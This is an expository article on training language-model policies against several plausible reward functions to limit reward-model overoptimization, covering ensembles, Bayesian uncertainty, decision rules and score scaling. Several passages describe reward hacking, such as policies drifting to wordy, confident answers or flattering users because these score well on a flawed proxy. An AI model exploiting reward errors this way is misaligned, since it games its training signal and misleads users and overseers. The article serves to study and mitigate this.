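# Optimizing a policy against a set of plausible reward functions

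## Why a policy is trained on several reward functions

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error to behave in ways that earn a high score, which a reward function assigns. A programmer can write this function for a board game, but nobody can write one that measures whether an answer to a medical question is helpful. Developers of language models therefore fit a reward function to human judgements. The fitted function has errors, and a system trained against it for long enough tends to exploit them. One remedy is to keep a set of reward functions that all fit the judgements and look for behaviour that does acceptably across the set. The rules for choosing such behaviour predate language models and come from decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, and operations research, which applies mathematics to planning problems.

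### Policies, rewards and human comparisons

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model the situation is a prompt x and the action is a response y, so the policy is the model's distribution over responses, π(y | x). A reward function r(x, y) scores each response. The expected reward of a policy is the average score of the responses it produces:

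J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ], with x drawn from the prompts and y from π.

A robot or a game-playing program takes many actions in a row, and its return is the sum of the rewards along the way, with later rewards discounted. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) write the expected return in terms of the occupancy measure, which lists how often a policy visits each pair of state and action, discounted over time. Expected return is the sum of visits times rewards over all pairs, so it is linear in the reward function. A policy's expected return under the average of two reward functions is therefore the average of its expected returns under each.

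Grand-Clément (2026) notes in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying all rewards by the same positive number, leaves the best policies unchanged. The units of a reward function therefore matter only when a policy is trained on several functions, because one with larger numbers can outweigh the rest.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, dropped the assumption that the environment supplies a reward. A person looked at pairs of short stretches of behaviour and said which was better. To turn such choices into scores, researchers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons:

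P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)])).

Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A response that scores one point higher than the other wins about 73% of the time, and one that scores two points higher wins about 88%. A reward model is a neural network, normally a language model altered to output a single number. It is trained to make the observed choices as probable as possible under this formula.

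Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts the pieces together. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, list the steps: collect comparisons between responses from a starting model, fit a reward model to them, then train the policy to score well on the reward model. The last step usually includes a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model π₀:

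KL(π, π₀) = E[ log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x) ], with y drawn from π.

Training then maximizes J(π) − β KL(π, π₀), where β sets the penalty for moving away from π₀. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) gives the best policy for this objective, which makes each response's probability proportional to π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β). When β is small, modest differences in score change these probabilities greatly. At β = 0.1, a one-point advantage in score multiplies a response's odds against another by about 22,000.

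Best-of-n is a simpler way to use a reward model and requires no further training. The starting model produces n responses, and the system returns the one with the highest reward. The divergence from the starting model is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 when n is 1,000.

### What happens when training goes on too long

The score used to train a policy is called the proxy reward, and the aim is to improve true quality. Measuring how the two diverge would require people to judge responses throughout a long training run, which is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores, the gold reward, as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They held back a tenth of the pairs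 for testing and trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimized a policy against each proxy, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n, and scored the results with the gold model without using those scores in the optimization.

At first both scores rose. Then the gold score levelled off and fell while the proxy score went on climbing. This is overoptimization. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b for constants fitted to each case, two short formulas describe the change in gold reward:

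- Best-of-n: d (a − b d)
- Reinforcement learning: d (a − b log d)

For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero when the KL divergence reaches four times its value at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, and it then held up to n = 60,000, so it does more than fit the data used to choose it.

The gold score declined less with larger proxies and more comparisons. The KL penalty made the gold score settle earlier but did not improve it at any given distance from the starting model, so the effect resembled stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. A more general problem is that the penalty applies to every departure from the starting model, including those that would be improvements under every plausible reward function.

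A gold reward model is a stand-in for people, and the experiment leaves out any gap between what labellers choose and what they want. But the pattern has also appeared well outside the original setting. Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found it in methods that train directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes it in ordinary training runs, where the policy drifts towards wordy, confident answers that score well but are no more helpful than before. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites recent OpenAI chat models' flattery of users as a sign that the problem persists despite attempts to fix it.

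Optimizing a policy against a proxy reward does not always make the true reward rise and then fall. Karwowski and colleagues saw this pattern in 19.3% of cases in a large sweep over small artificial environments, where they paired true and proxy reward functions at varying distances from each other.

More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-reward experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the attainable gain grows roughly with the square root of the smaller of the allowed KL divergence and the logarithm of the number of comparisons. When data is the limiting factor, going from 500 comparisons to 250,000 would raise the gain by only about 40%. Fresh comparisons on the trained policy's own responses help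 more than extra comparisons on old ones, since they cover the kinds of responses it now produces. When Wolf and colleagues repeated the whole cycle four times, overoptimization shrank, but a small amount remained.

### Why many reward functions fit the same data

Some of the ambiguity in a learned reward function is harmless. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt changes neither the fit nor the best policy. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that the constant does matter when comparing scores from several reward models, because a minimum or median over models with different constants is meaningless.

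Suppose people compared courses of behaviour an unlimited number of times and always chose exactly as the Bradley-Terry formula describes. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that the difference in return between two courses of behaviour could then be calculated from how often people preferred one to the other. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) concludes that if people can also observe everything relevant, their comparisons determine which policy is best.

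Perfectly consistent labellers would reveal less than inconsistent ones, because their choices give only a ranking. If someone always prefers X to Y and Y to Z, their choices don't show whether Y is nearly as good as X or barely better than Z. They therefore don't show whether getting Y for certain is better than an even chance of X or Z. A policy in an uncertain environment has to make choices of this kind.

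Real data sets are far from this ideal. They are finite, and people's choices don't follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. Human annotators typically agree with one another only 60 to 75% of the time, according to studies cited in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023). The most important problem for what follows is that the comparisons usually cover responses from an earlier model, and a trained policy produces different ones. On those unfamiliar responses, two reward functions with the same accuracy on the data can give very different scores, as Eisenstein and colleagues observed.

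### Why optimization leads to the points of disagreement

Suppose the proxy score is a response's true quality plus an error. Picking the response with the highest proxy score then favours both high quality and large positive errors. Gao and colleagues work through the simplest case, in which quality and error are independent and both follow a bell curve. If the two vary equally, half of any gain in proxy score is error, but the other half is real, so quality still improves as the proxy score rises.

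So ordinary noise cannot explain why quality eventually drops. Gao and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to responses unlike those in the training data. In their example, if longer answers were always better in the data, a reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and a policy trained against it will keep lengthening its answers after the extra length stops helping.

Plausible reward functions disagree mainly on responses unlike those in the data. On responses that resemble the data, a function with a large error would fit the comparisons badly and be ruled out, so the remaining functions give roughly the same scores. Large errors survive only where the data are thin. For example, one function may keep giving higher scores to longer answers without limit while another does not, and the comparisons cannot distinguish between them. A policy trained on the first function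 alone will move towards very long answers because they score highest, even though the second function would have scored them lower.

Karwowski and colleagues give a geometric version of the argument. The occupancy measures of all possible policies form a solid with flat faces and corners, and a reward function is a direction in that space. Training moves the policy in the proxy's direction until it reaches a corner. If the true reward points in a similar direction, most of this training increases it too. But the two rewards can be highest at different corners, so the last stretch of training, near the boundary, may reduce the true reward.

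Training a policy on several reward functions shows where they disagree. It cannot reveal a mistake that all of them share, and the designer still needs a rule for handling disagreements.

### Four rules and one example

The set contains k reward functions, and Jᵢ(π) is the expected reward of policy π under the i-th of them. Four rules for choosing a policy recur in the literature.

The mean rule chooses the policy with the highest average expected reward across the set:

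maximize over π: (1/k) Σᵢ Jᵢ(π)

Maximin chooses the policy whose lowest expected reward across the set is highest:

maximize over π: minᵢ Jᵢ(π)

Soft-min averages with extra weight on the low scores, and runs from the mean to the minimum as a temperature τ falls from very large values towards zero:

maximize over π: −τ log[ (1/k) Σᵢ exp(−Jᵢ(π)/τ) ]

Minimax regret chooses the policy whose largest shortfall from the best policy for any one reward function is smallest, with Jᵢ* for the expected reward of that best policy:

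minimize over π: maxᵢ [ Jᵢ* − Jᵢ(π) ]

Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, state maximin and minimax regret in this form for a region of possible reward functions, and *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) defines regret for a finite list. Work on language models often combines the scores for each response before averaging over prompts and responses. Coste and colleagues, for instance, take the mean or the minimum of the k scores for each response and train the policy on the result, and Hahami and colleagues also derive the soft-min formula for single responses. With the minimum or the soft-min, combining scores before averaging rather than after can change which policy ranks highest. The order makes no difference when there is only one prompt and the policy always gives the same response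 to it.

A small example shows how far apart the rules can be. A policy must answer one prompt and has three possible responses, A, B and C. Three reward functions fit the available comparisons equally well and score the responses on a common scale:

| Response | r₁ | r₂ | r₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A developer who trained on r₁ alone, or on r₂ alone, would get A and have no sign that a third function, equally consistent with the evidence, scores A at zero. If the developer uses all three functions and the policy must settle on one response, maximizing the mean gives A, maximin gives C, and minimax regret gives B.

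## Building the set and putting its members on one scale

The three reward functions in the example were given. In practice a developer has to build them, and how the developer does so determines which errors the set can guard against. The rules also compared scores across functions, which makes sense only if the functions share a scale. The usual training method does not give them one.

### Training several reward models

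The simplest way to build a set is to train a reward model several times from the same starting network on the same comparisons, with a different random seed each time. The members of such an ensemble differ slightly but perform almost identically on data similar to their training data. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, and on their two preference tasks the standard deviation in held-out accuracy was below one percentage point.

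Scores for a single response can still vary a lot. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten 2-billion-parameter reward models on the same data with the same settings. The models gave widely different scores to the same correct answer about who created Superman. Some of that spread may come from arbitrary constants in the scores (discussed below) rather than real disagreement.

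Varying the fine-tuning seed captures the randomness of a single training run but misses whatever the members have in common, such as labellers' mistakes, gaps in the data, and the features the network learned in pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also built ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds, and these were more diverse and more robust. This requires a complete pretraining run for each member. Their networks had at most 3 billion parameters, and doing the same with a much larger model would take far more compute.

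Members can also be trained on different data. Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, gave each of five members a random fifth of the comparisons. If a score depends on a few comparisons, members trained without them are likely to score differently, so this method captures some of the uncertainty from a limited sample. But each member learns from less data than a single model would, and any systematic gap in the full dataset, such as a lack of very long answers, will also be in every fifth.

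A full ensemble also takes a lot of compute and memory to use. Every member has to score every response the policy produces in training, so all the models have to stay in memory. In *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) argue that this makes ensembles impractical for large models. The same memory could hold one larger reward model, and larger reward models are harder to overoptimize.

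### Sharing most of the network

Most of a reward model is a language model that turns a prompt and response into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. A final linear layer, the head, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) describes an ensemble whose members share the language model but have separate heads. If the language model has M parameters and a head has L, then k members need M + kL parameters, instead of the k(M + L) needed for k separate reward models. A head typically has a few thousand weights and the language model has billions, so each extra member barely increases the total.

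In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) put three reward heads on one 1.3-billion-parameter model and used the lowest of the three scores as the reward. The resulting policy reached about the same gold reward as one trained on three separate models. The shared version needed only one pass through the comparisons, while the separate models had three. However, Ahmed and colleagues cite earlier work in which disagreement between heads on a shared network was only weakly related to the actual errors. They suspect the tasks explain the difference, since the earlier work used summarization and theirs used more open-ended instructions.

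As a compromise, each member can have its own low-rank adapter as well as its own head. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how the network processes its input while the original weights stay fixed, so members can differ in their embeddings too. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) reports that random starting points did not make members differ enough and that such ensembles estimated uncertainty poorly. It proposes an extra training term that favours adapters pointing in different directions. The term uses the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, as a stand-in for the number of independent directions in the matrix. This makes members disagree more, but how much they disagree then depends partly on the weight that the developer gives the term.

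Adapters save more memory than time. As Zhang and colleagues point out, every member still has to score every response.

### Calculating the uncertainty of one model

Another approach trains one reward model and calculates which others would fit the data about as well. In the Bayesian version, the developer starts with a prior distribution over reward functions and updates it with the data D:

P(r | D) ∝ P(r) × P(D | r)

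The result, called the posterior, is a reward set with a probability attached to each member. When the data are comparisons, the Bradley-Terry formula gives P(D | r). When they are demonstrations of good behaviour, P(D | r) comes from a model of how someone with reward function r would act.

Computing an exact posterior over billions of weights is infeasible, so researchers approximate it or restrict it to part of the network. Hahami and colleagues discuss posteriors over the last layer only, which give each response a mean score and a variance and require one pass through the network and a matrix calculation. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes a wider version, Laplace-LoRA, which fits a bell curve around the trained adapter weights. The paper's own method infers a distribution over rewards from a few demonstrations in the model's input.

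A last-layer posterior gives the variance directly, whereas a small ensemble estimates it badly. Hahami and colleagues give the relative error of a variance estimated from k scores as √(2/(k − 1)), which is 71% for five ensemble members and still 47% for ten.

Either kind of variance is useful only if it is larger where the errors are larger. Ordinary preference data make this hard, because a labeller who is 51% sure and one who is 99% sure record the same choice. Hahami and colleagues suggest recording how confident labellers are and training on those values with the Brier score, the squared gap between a predicted probability and the outcome.

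Zhang and colleagues turn the uncertainty in the last layer into a region around the trained model. Write the score as φ·e, where e is the embedding of a prompt and response and φ holds the weights of the head. Their set contains every φ in an ellipsoid around the trained weights φ̂:

(φ − φ̂)ᵀ M (φ − φ̂) ≤ b², with M = λI + Σ e eᵀ

The sum runs over all the responses in the preference data, λ is a small positive constant, and b sets the size of the region. Within this region, a response's score can differ from the trained score by at most b√(eᵀM⁻¹e).

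Suppose that all embeddings have length one, that n training responses point in exactly the same direction as the new response, and that all the others are perpendicular to it. The margin is then b/√(λ + n). With λ = 1, it is b for a response unlike anything in the data and b/10 for one with 99 matching examples, so the set is widest for unfamiliar responses. The developer needs to compute M⁻¹ only once. If the embedding has 4,096 entries, each response then takes about 17 million multiplications, far fewer than a pass through a network with billions of weights.

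The theory behind the margin assumes an infinitely wide network and leaves out a constant error term. The region also takes the embedding as given. Eisenstein and colleagues note that such sets cover uncertainty from the limited number of comparisons, but not uncertainty from the representations learned in pretraining. If the embedding does not separate a true answer from a confident false one, no head in the ellipsoid can tell them apart.

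Another problem is that M counts each response separately, while Bradley-Terry training learns only from the difference between the two responses in a pair. A feature that both responses always share therefore appears well covered, even though the comparisons carry no information about its value.

### Using a person's answers or an assumed correlation

Regan and Boutilier treat the rewards for all state-action pairs as one long vector r and write everything known about it as linear inequalities, Cr ≤ d. The set contains every vector that satisfies these inequalities, so they build it without a reward model. The inequalities can come from an expert's initial bounds, observed behaviour, or a user's answers to questions of the form "Is this reward at least b?"

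People find it hard to put a number on how much they value an outcome, so they can compare it with a gamble instead. The best outcome is worth 1 and the worst is worth 0. The user chooses between getting the outcome for certain and a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability b and the worst otherwise. If the user chooses the certain outcome, it is worth at least b to them.

This set includes every reward function consistent with the answers, so it does not depend on chance in a training run. However, one mistaken answer can exclude the true reward function. Building the set also takes many questions. If each question halves the remaining range for one reward, seven questions narrow a range of 10 to less than 0.1, so 500 state-action pairs would need 3,500 questions. Regan and Boutilier found that much less precision is enough when the questions concentrate on rewards that could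 change the policy.

Finding a policy's largest regret over such a set exactly can also take a lot of computation, because it requires an optimization with a yes-or-no variable for every pair of state and action. A language model has far too many possible responses to give each one a variable.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, need much less information. They assume only that the true reward has a given correlation ρ with the proxy on the states and actions that a reference policy visits, and their set contains every reward function with that correlation. At ρ = 1, the set contains only the proxy, possibly in different units. At ρ = 0.8, the proxy leaves 36% of the variance in the true reward unexplained, and that part can take any form. The set can therefore account for errors that every member of a trained ensemble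 would share.

Choosing ρ is difficult because nobody observes the true reward. The correlation also doesn't limit rewards where the reference policy never goes, so some functions in the set make those regions arbitrarily bad. Liu and colleagues offer a narrower version for cases where the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. Both versions require an estimate of how often the trained policy visits each state and action relative to the reference policy, and poor estimates make the result less robust.

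### Uncertainty about one reward or differences between people

All the sets so far contain rival hypotheses about one true reward function. At most one hypothesis is exactly right, and more evidence can rule out the others. A set can also contain the reward functions of different people, which can all be right at once. More evidence then makes each function more accurate but does not remove the differences between them.

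If r₃ in the example describes a third of the users, response A is certain to be worth nothing to those users. If r₃ is instead a hypothesis about all users with a probability of one third, there is a one-third chance that A is worth nothing to any of them. The mean rule gives the same answer in both cases, but its weights are population shares in the first and probabilities in the second.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) builds a set of the second kind from comparisons that record who made each choice. Its algorithm starts with one reward model per group. It assigns each person to the model that makes that person's choices most probable, refits each model to the people assigned to it, and repeats. In a test with 60 simulated users from two groups, it sorted all of them correctly after four rounds. Each step of policy training then aims to raise the expected reward of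 the group for which it is currently lowest.

Chakraborty and colleagues use the minimum as a rule of fairness, based on the egalitarian principle that society should make its worst-off members as well off as possible. They object to using a single reward model because it mostly learns the majority's preferences. When one group had ten times as many users as the other, a single model predicted the majority's choices 72% of the time but the minority's only 42% of the time, worse than guessing.

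The gain from the new method is less clear. On one pair of groups, its policy beat the base model in 57.5% and 60% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, against 56% and 52% for a policy trained on a single reward model with equal numbers from each group. The test used only 50 prompts.

John Rawls, the philosopher closely associated with this idea of fairness, warned against confusing it with caution. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974), he called the maximin standard of fairness and the maximin rule for choice under uncertainty "two very different things" and set out to defend the first without relying on the second. A developer could give priority to the worst-off users and still think it excessive to plan for the worst hypothesis.

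Real sets often combine disagreement between groups with uncertainty about what each group wants. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) points out that MaxMin-RLHF estimates the reward function of a small minority inaccurately, and proposes learning traits that the groups share so that data from one group improves the estimates for another. The group that most needs protection may therefore be the one whose wishes are least certain, and a full treatment would need a set of plausible reward functions for each group.

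The opposite mistake is to treat disagreement between people as noise. In one experiment, Banerjee and colleagues asked language models to represent a diverse population and give a range of scores for each text, then used the midpoint as the true reward. By that definition, a text that half the population loves and half hates has the same true reward as one that everybody finds mediocre.

### Why the minimum needs a common zero

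Bradley-Terry training leaves each reward model with an arbitrary constant for each prompt, and how much this matters depends on the rule for combining the rewards. Adding a constant c to one of k reward functions raises the mean expected reward by c/k for every policy, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Regret compares a policy with the best one under the same reward function, so the constant cancels. But if the rule takes the minimum, a function with a low enough constant will supply the minimum for every response, so the other functions will have no influence. A soft-min or median can go wrong in a similar way.

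In the example, adding 10 to r₃ turns its scores for A, B and C into 10, 13 and 14. r₃ still predicts the same choices by labellers, but the lowest scores of A, B and C change from 0, 3 and 4 to 9, 6 and 4, so maximin switches from C to A, which r₃ ranks last. The mean still selects A, and minimax regret still selects B.

Rescaling a function can do more damage. Multiplying the original r₃ by 10 gives 0, 30 and 40, and all three choices change:

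- The mean switches from A to C, which now averages 16, against 14.7 for B and 6.3 for A.
- Maximin switches from C to B, whose lowest score is 6, against 4 for C and 0 for A.
- Minimax regret switches from B to C, whose largest regret is 6, against 10 for B and 40 for A.

The Bradley-Terry formula gives the units some meaning, because a gap of one point always corresponds to a 73% chance that the higher-scoring response is preferred. But training may determine the scale of the scores only loosely. If a reward model ranks every pair in the data correctly, multiplying its scores by any number greater than one makes the observed choices more probable, so a model trained for longer may have larger scores for that reason alone.

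When the rewards come from different people, their units also depend on how consistently those people choose. A group that chooses erratically gets small gaps between scores even if the outcomes matter greatly to its members. Chakraborty and colleagues compare the groups' expected rewards directly, so an arbitrary constant could determine which group counts as worst off.

### Ways to fix the scale

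Eisenstein and colleagues remove the arbitrary constants during training. For each pair, with y⁺ the preferred response and y⁻ the other, the loss to minimize becomes:

−log P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) + η [ r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻) ]²

Here η is a small positive number. Scores of 12 and 11 add up to 23 and incur a penalty. Lowering both by 11.5 gives 0.5 and −0.5, which removes the penalty and leaves the predicted choice unchanged. For every member of the ensemble, zero now means roughly the average quality of the responses in the data for that prompt. The penalty applies only to training prompts, so the constants may still differ between members on new ones. It also does little to equalize the members' units. Reward models trained on ratings of single responses, such as toxicity labels, need no correction because they have no arbitrary constant.

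Yan and colleagues fix the zero and the range together. They first train an ordinary reward model and record its predicted probability p that the preferred response wins. They then train each head to give that response a score of α(p − ½) and the other response α(½ − p), where α is a constant, so all the targets lie between −α/2 and α/2. This shrinks large differences in quality, because winning probabilities of 98% and 99.9% have almost the same target. More seriously, every head learns from targets produced by the same first model, so its mistakes can enter the whole set.

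Another method is to subtract the score that the same reward function gives to a reference response for the same prompt, which cancels the constant. Zhang and colleagues do this, mainly to keep their method from becoming too pessimistic. The choice of reference strongly affects maximin. The reference scores zero under every function, so maximin chooses another response only if every function in the set scores it higher. In the example, no response beats another under all three functions, so maximin chooses whichever of A, B and C is the reference. If the developer instead subtracts the best score attainable under each function, maximin becomes minimax regret.

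Standardizing gives every reward function the same mean and standard deviation over the reference policy's behaviour. Liu and colleagues impose this on their whole set and show that the choice of mean and standard deviation does not affect which policy is best. With a few separately trained models, standardizing can mislead, because a function that gives all the responses similar scores will count as much as one that gives them very different scores, even if the first is correct.

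The table shows how five treatments of the scores change the choice of a single response in the example:

| Treatment of the scores | Mean | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | A | C | B |
| Add 10 to r₃ | A | A | B |
| Multiply r₃ by 10 | C | B | C |
| Subtract each function's average over A, B and C | A | B | B |
| Stretch each function to run from 0 to 1 | A | B | B |

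When the reward functions are rival hypotheses, a response whose value is well known can serve as the zero point. Different people's rewards have no such obvious zero point, since an answer that suits one group may be poor for another. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) compares each group's welfare with the best that a fixed lottery over responses could give that group, so a group doesn't count as badly off just because its scores are all small.

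## Averaging the reward functions

The mean rule ignores disagreement among the reward functions. In the example, responses A, B and C average 6.33, 5.67 and 4, so the rule selects A even though r₃ scores it at zero. This choice maximizes expected reward if the three functions are equally likely to be the true one.

### Why only the mean matters

Suppose a developer gives each reward function r a probability P(r). To evaluate a policy, the developer averages its expected reward over the functions:

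Σ P(r) E[ r(x, y) ] = E[ Σ P(r) r(x, y) ] = E[ r̄(x, y) ]

Both sums run over the reward functions, and r̄ is the mean reward function, which gives each response its average score. The first step swaps the order of two averages, which works because the policy produces its responses without knowing which function is true. Maximizing expected reward over the distribution is therefore the same as maximizing reward under r̄. A KL penalty doesn't change this, since it doesn't depend on the reward. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) use this result in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* to simplify a harder problem, in which the developer is also unsure of the probabilities. Each candidate distribution still matters only through its mean.

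A risk-neutral person values a gamble at its average payoff. A risk-neutral Bayesian should therefore train on the posterior mean reward and has no reason to add a worst-case term, which could only lower the expected reward or leave it unchanged. The mean already weights bad cases by their probability. If r₃ becomes more likely while r₁ and r₂ remain equally likely, the best response changes from A to B when r₃'s probability exceeds 45%, and from B to C when it exceeds 75%.

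Risk neutrality is a strong assumption about the units of reward, because it requires an even chance of 0 or 10 to be exactly as good as a certain 5. Bradley-Terry scores measure how reliably labellers choose one response over another, and nothing guarantees that people would value a gamble at its average score.

The mean also discards information that matters when a system can offer several responses. Suppose a request has two possible readings, and each of two equally likely reward functions gives 1 to the answer for one reading and 0 to the other. Each answer then has a mean reward of ½, so a policy that always gives the same answer scores as well as one that varies. In *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) instead draw several responses and count only the best one under each reward function. With two draws,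 the repetitive policy still scores ½, but an even mix of the two answers scores ¾. Taking the best of several responses is not linear, so this score can't be computed from the mean reward function alone.

### Independent errors and the optimizer's curse

Training on the mean of five reward models is training on a single reward function, so any benefit must come from that function being more accurate. If k models have independent errors, each with standard deviation σ, the error of their mean has standard deviation σ/√k.

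Smaller errors matter especially when a policy looks for the highest score. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, show that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is right on average. The short proof in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) compares the chosen option with the one that is truly best:

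estimate(chosen) − value(chosen) ≥ estimate(chosen) − value(best) ≥ estimate(best) − value(best)

The first inequality holds because no option is worth more than the best one, and the second holds because the chosen option has the highest estimate. The last expression averages zero, so the first expression must average at least zero.

If the options are equally good and the errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 on average with three options and by 1.54 with ten. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) has a formula that gives about 2.5 for 100 options. Averaging five independent models divides this error by √5, to about 1.1.

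The choice of response matters only when the responses differ in quality. If they are all equally good, the developer is only misled about how good the chosen one is. The table also covers the case where the true quality of the 100 responses follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, so a perfect reward model would find a response 2.51 above average.

| Models averaged | Overestimate, all responses equally good | Overestimate, quality varies | Winner's true quality, quality varies |
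|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 5 | 1.12 | 0.46 | 2.29 |
| 25 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 2.46 |

Five models recover most of the lost quality, and the next twenty add little.

The optimizer's curse weakens as the options move further apart, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. For three options whose true values are one error standard deviation apart, they originally reported an expected disappointment of 0.22. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, raised it to 0.54 after finding a mistake in their simulation. Choosing by one estimate of each option finds the best one 73% of the time. Their table implies that choosing by the average of five estimates of each would raise this to about 94%.

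All these figures are for errors that are independent across both models and responses. If all the models make the same error about a response, averaging doesn't reduce it.

Averaging weakens the curse, whereas Smith and Winkler's own remedy removes it, provided that its assumptions about probabilities are right. They combine each estimate with a prior and choose the option with the highest posterior mean. If true quality has mean m and variance τ², and the estimate's error has variance σ², then:

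posterior mean = m + [ τ² / (τ² + σ²) ] × (estimate − m)

With m = 0 and τ = 1, a familiar response with a score of 2 and an error standard deviation of 0.5 has a posterior mean of 1.6. An unfamiliar response with a score of 3 and an error standard deviation of 2 has a posterior mean of 0.6. The familiar response therefore ranks higher, even though the formula has no worst-case term.

A plain average of reward models does not make this correction. The argument that only the mean matters applies to the posterior mean, so it supports averaging the reward models from five training runs only to the extent that their average approximates the posterior mean.

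Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply the probabilities. Smith and Winkler use a hierarchical Bayesian analysis, as does a similar paper published a year after theirs and discussed in *The optimizer's curse* (2026). This kind of analysis can estimate the spread of true values from the whole batch of estimates, but it still requires the size of the errors, which is hardest to know for responses unlike the training data.

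### How quickly the average converges

In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) treat n reward models as independent draws from one distribution, such as repeated training runs. The average of infinitely many draws would be the expected reward function. They prove (Theorem 3) that the gold reward of a policy trained on the average of n models converges to that of a policy trained on the expected reward function, at a rate of 1/√n. Halving the bound on the gap therefore takes four times as many models.

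The proof starts with any two reward functions r and s and measures the distance between them as the root-mean-square difference in their scores over the starting model's responses. The gold rewards of the two resulting policies differ by at most

K × (standard deviation of the gold reward) × (distance between r and s), with K ≤ exp(2B/β)/β,

where β is the strength of the KL penalty and no score is larger than B in size. Averaging n independent models then reduces the typical distance from the expected function by a factor of √n, which gives the rate.

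The theorem assumes that all scores are bounded and that the policy is exactly optimal for the KL-penalized objective. Bradley-Terry training does not guarantee bounded scores, although a developer can bound them by clipping. Ordinary reinforcement learning does not produce an exactly optimal policy. In Monteiro Paes and colleagues' own experiments, standard methods fell well short of the optimum, while best-of-n came close to it.

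The limit on K also grows very quickly as the KL penalty shrinks. For scores between −1 and 1, it is about 7.4 at β = 1, 109 at β = 0.5 and almost five billion at β = 0.1. Gold rewards on this scale can't differ by more than 2, so at β = 0.1 the theorem guarantees nothing for an ensemble of realistic size. The optimal policy's exponential form causes this growth by magnifying errors in the scores when β is small.

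The true gap may be far smaller than this worst-case limit, but Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not test ensembles. Adding more models brings the policy closer to the one trained on the expected reward function, but that function may not match the gold reward.

### Averaging weights instead of scores

In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) average the reward models' weights instead of their scores, which avoids running a full ensemble. They fine-tune several reward models from the same pretrained network, varying the order of the data, the learning rate and other settings. They then average each weight across the models and use the resulting network as the reward model. Training takes as much computation as it does for an ensemble, but scoring a response takes only one pass through one network.

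Averaging the weights works here because fine-tuning moves the models only a short way from their common starting point, whereas averaging the weights of two unrelated networks would normally produce a useless one. Over short distances, a network's output changes almost linearly with its weights, so the averaged network's scores are close to the average of the separate scores. Ramé and colleagues found that averaging weights and averaging scores were about equally accurate on summaries unlike the training data.

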